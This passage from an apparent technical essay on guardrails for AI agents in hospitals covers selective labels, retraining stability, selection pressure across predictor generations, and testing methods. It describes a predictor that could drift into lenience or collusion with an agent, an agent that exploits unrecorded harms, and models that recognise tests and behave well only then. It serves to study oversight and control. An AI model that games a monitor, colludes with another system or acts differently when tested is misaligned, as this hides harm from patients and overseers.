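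The honest posterior should avoid this mistake. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues include variables that represent which statements enter the dataset, so the posterior can take into account that someone chose which discharges to allow. But it can't supply the missing outcomes. The paper requires data to become more informative as they grow, but only about things that have some chance of being observed or that follow from such observations. The outcome of an action that the guardrail always blocks may not meet either condition.

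The most direct remedy is to approve a few blocked requests at random and see what happens. In the first month of the example, the guardrail blocked 1,431 requests, of which 981 were harmful. Approving 1 percent of the blocked requests would give the vendor about 14 new outcomes but let through about 10 harmful changes, one and a half times as many as the guardrail missed. Random approval is acceptable only for harms that are small or reversible.

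Statistical adjustment avoids that harm but depends on strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under two of them. Among cases that look the same in the data, the decision must not depend on the outcome, and every kind of case must have some chance of approval. A guardrail with a fixed threshold breaks the second assumption, because it never approves a request whose estimate is above the threshold. Without any assumptions, the first month's record shows only that between 19 and 1,450 of the 10,000 requests were harmful. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the usual corrections for biased samples often fail here even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew.

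*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes using expert judgement to fill some of the gaps in the record. If pharmacists almost always reject a certain kind of change, the vendor can treat their agreement as evidence that the change is harmful. In the paper's simulations, a method of this kind did best in every case except its failure mode. The hospital would have to watch for false beliefs that all the pharmacists share. It should also not treat an earlier predictor as one of the experts, because the new predictor would then learn the old one's mistakes.

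Differences between decision-makers can help too. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one decision-maker might have approved a case that another rejected. Several hospitals could share their records and learn from each other's approvals. They would learn little if their predictors all came from the same base model and blocked the same requests. Patients at the most lenient hospital would also bear most of the risk.

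### Running both loops together

The record can also be incomplete for requests that the guardrail approved. Suppose that 8 of the 10 harmful requests misjudged in the first month would cause harm that appears in the hospital's records, such as an emergency admission. The other 2 would cause harm that does not appear there, for example because the patients go to another hospital.

After the fourth month, the vendor retrains the predictor on the record. The new version recognises the 8 and others like them, and the guardrail now approves only 1 percent of such requests. The agent's vendor continues as before:

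| Month | Approved harmful changes whose harm is recorded | Approved harmful changes whose harm is not recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67 | 17 |
| 5 | 1 | 33 |
| 6 | 0 | 67 |
| 7 | 0 | 133 |
| 8 | 0 | 263 |

Retraining at first reduces the total, from 84 to about 35 in the fifth month. By the eighth month the record contains no harm, but the guardrail approves 263 harmful changes. Neither system aims for this result. The predictor learns to block the harms that appear in the record, and the agent's training increases the number of requests that still earn reward. Adding a penalty for recorded harm to the agent's reward would miss the same unrecorded harms.

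The example assumes that nobody notices the extra harm in any other way, which becomes less plausible as the number of harms grows. The hospital can improve its chances of noticing with an independent follow-up. Suppose nurses contact the patients affected by a random 1 percent of approved changes and find every harm among them. They would have a 15 percent chance of finding at least one unrecorded harm in the fourth month and a 93 percent chance in the eighth. A larger sample in the first months after each new version would detect the problem sooner.

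### When repeated retraining settles down

A vendor might hope that after enough rounds of retraining the predictor would stop changing, and that this would mean it was reliable. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied when retraining settles down. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises while a model with parameters θ is in use. Each new model minimises the average loss ℓ on the data that arose under the last one:

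θ_next = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_last)

A model is stable if this procedure returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how much the data can shift when the parameters change by a given amount. γ describes how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of the three conditions behind these constants fails, retraining never settles in some cases.

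Suppose that nurses telephone more patients after an early discharge when the predictor's estimate for such discharges is higher. The actual risk is then

risk = 0.9% − s × estimate

and never below zero. With squared error as the loss, the condition for convergence is s < 1. If s is 0.5 and the first version estimates 0.2 percent, later versions estimate 0.8, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.575 percent, and so on toward 0.6 percent, which is stable. If s is 1.5, the estimates are 0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.9, 0 and 0.9 percent, and they keep alternating between the last two values. From then on each version is wrong by 0.9 percentage points, although its training data were accurate.

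A hospital with a guardrail may not meet the condition. Raising the estimate for a certain change from 0.99 to 1.01 percent can turn every approval of that change into a block, so a tiny difference in the predictor can make a large difference in the data. A neural network's loss also generally lacks the required shape as a function of its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of the network's predictions, but a threshold still causes jumps in the data. The agent's training adds another difficulty, because the agent's requests in any month depend on all the verdicts so far. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), some later work covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models.

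Even a stable predictor may be unsafe, because stability only means that the predictor fits the data produced while it is in use. In the eighth month of the example, the predictor forecasts no recorded harm from the changes it approves, and the record contains none, so retraining on that record would not change the predictor.

A predictor can also get stuck being too strict. An estimate that is too low gets corrected if the harm is recorded, but once an estimate is high enough that the guardrail blocks every request of that kind, no new outcomes arrive to bring it down. Suppose a certain kind of request carries a 0.4 percent risk, the hospital approves 250 of them a year, and each new predictor relies only on the latest year's outcomes. There is an 8 percent chance of three or more harms in a year, which would put the estimate above the 1 percent threshold, and the guardrail would then block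 all such requests from then on. If the hospital has many kinds of request like this, it will be blocking about a third of those kinds after five years.

Stability doesn't even guarantee accuracy compared with other possible models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) measures each model by its performative risk, its average loss on the data that arise when that model is in use. It proves that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of all. For a simple case, take the loss θ²/2 − zθ and suppose the average of z is 0.75θ. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ approaches zero. But the performative risk is

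θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −θ²/4

which is highest at zero. Retraining therefore converges to the worst model.

Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk instead would reward a predictor for its effects on the data, which consequence-invariant training rules out.

### Selection across generations of predictors

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow developers to learn from deployment only through a new dataset. If a patient is harmed after an approval, the developers may record the harm and include it in the next predictor's training data, but they may not use it to choose among saved versions of the current predictor.

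This rule prevents training from rewarding a predictor for influencing its successor's data, but the first predictor's verdicts still affect what the second one learns. In the earlier example, if the first predictor lets the hospital stop the nurses' follow-up calls, complications go unrecorded. A successor that doesn't account for the missing records would also be lenient about such requests, even though the developers didn't select for leniency.

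Selecting among learners adds a more serious danger, because it can favour those that influence their own later data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. In small simulated tests, each learner was rewarded only for its immediate result, so ordinary training gave it no reason to influence later data. When the researchers added an outer loop that compared several learners and copied the more successful ones, some learners began to give up immediate reward for better conditions later. In a simulated recommendation service, strong outer loops also improved results partly by changing the population of users. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that they did not benefit from their own influence, prevented the effect in the simple tests.

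None of these learners estimated harm, and the simulations were much simpler than a hospital. But a vendor that deploys several predictors and keeps the one with the best results runs the same kind of outer loop. Even if each training run satisfied every requirement of consequence-invariant training, the vendor's choice between runs would still reward predictors for their effects.

The effect can build up quickly if customers prefer a convenient predictor. The vendor described earlier makes ten versions and keeps the one with the fewest complaints. If the versions' estimates differ in log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.2 and the most lenient version is the one kept, this lowers the log-odds of every estimate by 0.31 on average. If the next ten versions start from that one and vary by the same amount, the total reduction after five generations is 1.54. The estimate for a change with a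 true risk of 4.1 percent would then be about 0.9 percent, and the guardrail would approve the change.

If the vendor instead trained every generation from scratch, the choice would lower the estimate only to about 3 percent, however many generations passed, because a bias in the weights would not accumulate. But the vendor could still pass the bias on by adjusting the training method each time to get a more convenient predictor.

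This leniency is general so far, but the danger is greater if most complaints concern one agent's blocked requests. The vendor would then keep predictors that are lenient about that agent's plans and may be accurate about everything else. After enough generations, the predictor could learn a policy of approving those plans. If the plans were harmful, this would be collusion as defined earlier, even though nobody intended it and no single training run rewarded it.

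Developers still need to learn from failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal access to an agent after failures that its earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in use. This is sensible for an agent, but the equivalent for a predictor under the 2026 paper's rule is to add the failures to the next dataset and train on it.

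The rule has a drawback when a better version already exists. If one version approved a harmful change last month and another would have blocked it, the obvious response is to switch. A vendor can make that comparison safer by testing each version on records from hospitals that used a different one, an approach borrowed from Krueger and colleagues. A version's influence on its own results then can't improve its test score. The vendor would need comparable hospitals, and the records would still lack outcomes for any changes the other predictor blocked.

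Even if every vendor follows the rule, hospitals may buy whichever predictor interferes least, and the market would then select for lenient ones. A hospital can avoid contributing to this by choosing its predictor on fixed tests and handling complaints through the scaffold. If staff find the guardrail blocks too much, the hospital can raise the threshold from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, which leaves a record of who accepted the extra risk. Switching to a more lenient predictor could let through the same requests without anyone having to admit the risk had changed.

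## Testing the agent and the predictor together

A hospital that uses fixed tests to choose its predictor needs to know how far it can trust a good result. The simplest test is to give the predictor many requests that experts already know are harmful and count how many the guardrail allows.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the guardrail allows none of 30,000 independent harmful requests. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be

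(1 − p)^30,000

If 30,000 independent trials produce no misses, the assessor can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 in 10,000, because at that rate there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no misses. In general, n trials without a miss support a limit of about 3/n. A single miss in 30,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 6,300.

Only harmful requests count as trials. If the assessor replays 30,000 ordinary requests and 2 percent are harmful, the test has 600 trials, and a clean result supports a limit of 0.5 percent. The trials also have to be independent. The predictor tends to judge rewordings alike, so 30,000 harmful requests made by rewording each of 300 plans 100 times may count as little more than 300 trials. A clean result would then support a limit of about 1 percent.

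The limit covers only the kind of request that the assessor sampled. Past incidents leave out harms that nobody noticed and requests that a searching agent would find. The assessor should therefore also let the agent search against the predictor in a simulated hospital, and count each whole search as one trial. If the agent makes 300 searches of 100 versions each and never gets a harmful plan approved, the limit is about 1 percent per search, even though the predictor has given 30,000 verdicts. This limit applies only to this agent with this number of attempts.

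### Separating a shared base from general weakness

Suppose these tests do turn up missed harms. The agent and the predictor both come from base model A, and the guardrail misses 8 percent of the agent's harmful requests. The shared base may be to blame, but the predictor may also be weak in general, or this agent's requests may be hard for any predictor to judge. To find out, the assessor needs an agent and a predictor from each of two base models, and has to test all four pairs. With invented miss rates, the results might be:

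| | Predictor from base A | Predictor from base B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from base A | 8% | 5% |
| Agent from base B | 4% | 6% |

Sharing a base adds 2.5 percentage points on average:

(8 + 6)/2 − (5 + 4)/2 = 2.5

Each agent and each predictor appears once on each side of the subtraction, so their general strengths and weaknesses cancel. An assessor who tested only A's agent would have found a 3-point difference between the predictors and might have concluded that A's predictor was much worse. Across both agents, A's predictor misses 6 percent and B's misses 5.5 percent.

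The comparison needs a lot of data. With 1,000 harmful requests for each pair, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from about 1.1 to 3.9 points, but with 300 it includes zero. The developers also have to train both predictors the same way and both agents the same way, or the table will mix the effect of the base model with the effect of the training.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used a larger version of this design for a different question in *EvalDetectBench*. They had each of six models judge whether real coding conversations involving those same six models came from a test or from actual use. The average "test" score was 0.498 when the judge and the model in the conversation came from the same family and 0.521 when they did not, so family made little difference. The model in the conversation mattered much more, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations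 as the most like actual use. If the researchers had only asked Claude models about Claude conversations, they could have mistaken this for a family preference.

Other studies have found such a preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared the ratings of nine language models with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers, so that real differences in quality would not count as bias. Some of the models still overrated answers from their own family. The hospital also needs such an independent standard, because it cannot calculate a miss rate without knowing which requests are harmful. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also pairs each judge with each model family, but no judge scores its own outputs, so a preference for its family can be separated from a preference for its own outputs.

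We could not infer intent even from a well-measured effect of 2.5 points, because any of three causes could produce the same four numbers. A's agent and predictor may have the same blind spots, the agent may be better at guessing the verdicts of a predictor that resembles it, or the predictor may have a policy of favouring the agent's plans.

Finding no effect would not rule out collusion either. If both predictors had learned to protect any agent that faced shutdown, all four miss rates could rise by the same amount and the difference would still be zero. A policy that applied to only one rare plan would probably not show up in the table.

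### Crediting the same action to different authors

The assessor can test for favouritism more directly by changing only the stated author of an action. The assessor could send the predictor the same scheduling change four times, attributed in turn to a pharmacist, the agent, another company's agent, and no one.

An honest predictor may have good reason to give a different verdict when someone else proposes the same change. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, the record of a claim includes its author, place and date, so that the predictor can give reliable sources more weight. Suppose that, among changes that look the same on paper, 1 percent of those proposed by pharmacists have led to serious harm, compared with 3 percent of those proposed by the agent, because the agent tends to leave out complications. The predictor should then estimate the risk at 1 percent for the pharmacist and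 3 percent for the agent. Returning 1 percent for both would ignore evidence, and returning 0.3 percent for the agent would be a warning sign, because it would favour the agent despite the agent's worse record.

The assessor can reduce the legitimate part of the difference by adding the facts that the author's name might hint at, such as the complications. Any difference that remains is harder to justify.

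A label naming a statement's author seems to have little effect on existing models. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models how far they agreed with identical statements credited to a person, to a language model or to nobody. Overall, they agreed slightly less with statements credited to a language model. OpenAI's o3-mini agreed more with either label than with none, but by less than 1 percent.

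However, a test that varies only the authorship label may understate how much a model favours its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes. Telling a model that it had written the code usually moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The ratings became much more favourable when the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve code in which it had followed planted malicious instructions.

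The bias was strongest when the model had written the code itself, and it often disappeared when another model had written it. In the test of correctness, a model that judged code in a fresh conversation rated a correct solution above an incorrect one 99 percent of the time. When it wrote and rated the code in the same reply, the rate fell to 89 percent. A test on stored examples from other models would not have shown this decline, so the hospital should test the predictor on live requests from the agent it will guard, in the format the scaffold will use.

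Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that these models were scheming. They conclude that failures resembling collusion can happen without scheming, so such a failure is not decisive evidence of it. Their tasks were simple, and judging each action in a fresh conversation largely avoids the problem. Scientist AI should avoid it too, since its predictor has no memory between queries. But a vendor trying to save computation could bring the problem back by having one model propose an action and then assess it in the same conversation.

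### Checking that a claim does not count as a fact

The agent's request will often contain claims, so the assessor should also check how the predictor treats them. Bengio and colleagues suggest using minimal pairs, which are two queries that differ in only one respect. For example, one query might state a claim as fact and the other might report that somebody said it.

In the scheduling example, the risk of serious harm was 0.2 percent if patients received their reminders and 8 percent if many did not, and the evidence favoured neither. Suppose the software vendor would say that every patient receives the reminders in 95 percent of cases where this is true and 80 percent of cases where it is false. The vendor's statement then raises the probability that it is true from 50 to about 54 percent, and the correct estimates are:

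| What the predictor learns about reminders | Correct estimate of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.1% |
| The vendor stated that every patient receives them | 3.8% |
| Every patient receives them | 0.2% |

A predictor that returns 0.2 percent in the second case has treated the vendor's claim as a fact. One that returns about 4 percent in all three cases has failed to use a fact that should have changed its answer.

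Bengio and colleagues propose checking that the predictor's answers are consistent with each other. They also propose asking it factual questions on subjects where the training data contain mostly claims. For example, a hospital could ask whether night nurses check the infusion pumps every hour, when the records contain only the nurses' reports that they do. An observer on the ward could then find out how often they check.

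Failing such tests is good evidence of a fault, but passing them is weaker evidence of reliability. A predictor that takes "harm" to mean "recorded harm" could still answer consistently in every wording and language. The tests would also miss a policy that applies only to rare requests, unless one of the pairs happened to trigger it.

### Searching for dangerous predictors with similar losses

As well as testing the finished predictor, the vendor can test the safety theorem's assumption that dangerous predictors are rare within each loss band. Bengio and colleagues propose the search mentioned earlier in Remark 5.29 of their paper. Testers look for dangerous predictors among many with similar losses.

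Suppose 20 predictors have similar losses and the testers show that 3 are dangerous. If only 1 in 10,000 such predictors were dangerous, the chance of finding at least 3 among 20 would be about one in a billion. The result would refute a claim that dangerous predictors were that rare.

If the testers find no dangerous predictors, the vendor can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 14 percent are dangerous. This limit assumes that the testers would recognise every dangerous predictor. If they would recognise only 30 percent, the limit rises to about 46 percent. That is why Bengio and colleagues say that such searches can refute the claim but not certify it.

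It is also difficult to tell whether training made dangerous predictors common or whether they were already common among networks with that loss. The vendor would have to compare the trained networks with random ones that had the same loss, but a random network almost never predicts that well. Bengio and colleagues suggest using methods from statistical physics that estimate the frequency of rare states. They also mention stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the training steps and so explores more of the possible networks.

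Researchers could start with problems small enough to calculate the honest posterior exactly, such as the bandit game with 1,024 possible rules. They could then check directly which predictors were dangerous, though the share of dangerous ones might be very different among predictors large enough for a hospital.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these tests are less informative if the systems behave differently when they recognise a test, and language models can often distinguish tests from actual use. According to Li and colleagues, Joe Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models in 2025 on 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from actual use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of actual use, so guessing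 would score 0.5.

In 2026, Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts and found scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models they tested each scored higher than the same company's older ones, so later models may well do better still.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, but some models also bring up being tested unprompted. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs that tested for scheming. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), it often understood exactly what a test was for. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language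 Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Suppose a harmful plan needs both the agent and the predictor, and that each recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well when it does. If they recognise tests independently, both miss 4 percent of them. Only 1,200 of the 30,000 trials could then have revealed the plan, so a clean result supports a limit of 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. If a shared base makes them recognise exactly the same tests, 6,000 trials could have revealed the plan, and the limit is 1 in 2,000. If either system recognises every test, a clean result supports no limit. The 80 percent figure is invented, and an assessor cannot work out the real one from an AUROC.

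An honest predictor might also answer differently in a test. If it recognises that the hospital is simulated, it would correctly report that the probability of harm to a real patient is close to zero. The guardrail would then allow the action, and the assessor would wrongly count a missed harm. The scaffold can prevent this by querying the predictor for the probability that the action would cause harm if the request came from a working hospital.

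More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to make. Li and colleagues had a different model rewrite up to nine of the last messages in real conversations. The identity of the original model still explained 8 to 11 percent of the variation in the judges' scores, and rewriting more messages did not steadily reduce this. They recommend using real conversations from the same model family as the judge.

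The hospital could have its own agent write the test requests, mix them with real ones, and ask the predictor to tell them apart. If the predictor does no better than chance, the hospital can be more confident in a clean result. But a predictor could hide its ability by answering at random, and Li and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether models answer such questions honestly.

### What interpretability could add

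Interpretability research can examine a model's internal activity without having to rely on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that simple probes of this activity could distinguish test prompts from prompts in actual use in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows that the models represent some difference between them, but not that they act on it.

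Researchers can test whether a model acts on the difference by suppressing the relevant internal pattern. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which strengthening or removing such patterns changed safety-related behaviour. A vendor could repeat the harm tests with the pattern suppressed. If the miss rate rose from zero to 3 percent, the original result may have depended on the model recognising the test. Suppressing any pattern can damage a model, so the vendor should also suppress an unrelated pattern of the same strength for comparison.

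Probes could also help explain the 2.5 points in the two-by-two comparison. If the predictor returns 0.2 percent for a harmful request and a probe for harm also finds no sign of danger, a shared blind spot is the more likely explanation. If the probe indicates a much higher risk than the predictor's output, a shared blind spot is less likely. This would justify a closer investigation, but it would not prove that the predictor favours the agent, because a model may also fail to use information it represents internally.

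The vendor has to train a probe on cases with known outcomes, so the probe may detect only recorded harm. It may also miss knowledge that the model stores in a more complicated form. A probe requires access to the model's internal activity, which a vendor may not have if it adapts a closed model through another company's service, so the hospital should ask about access before buying.
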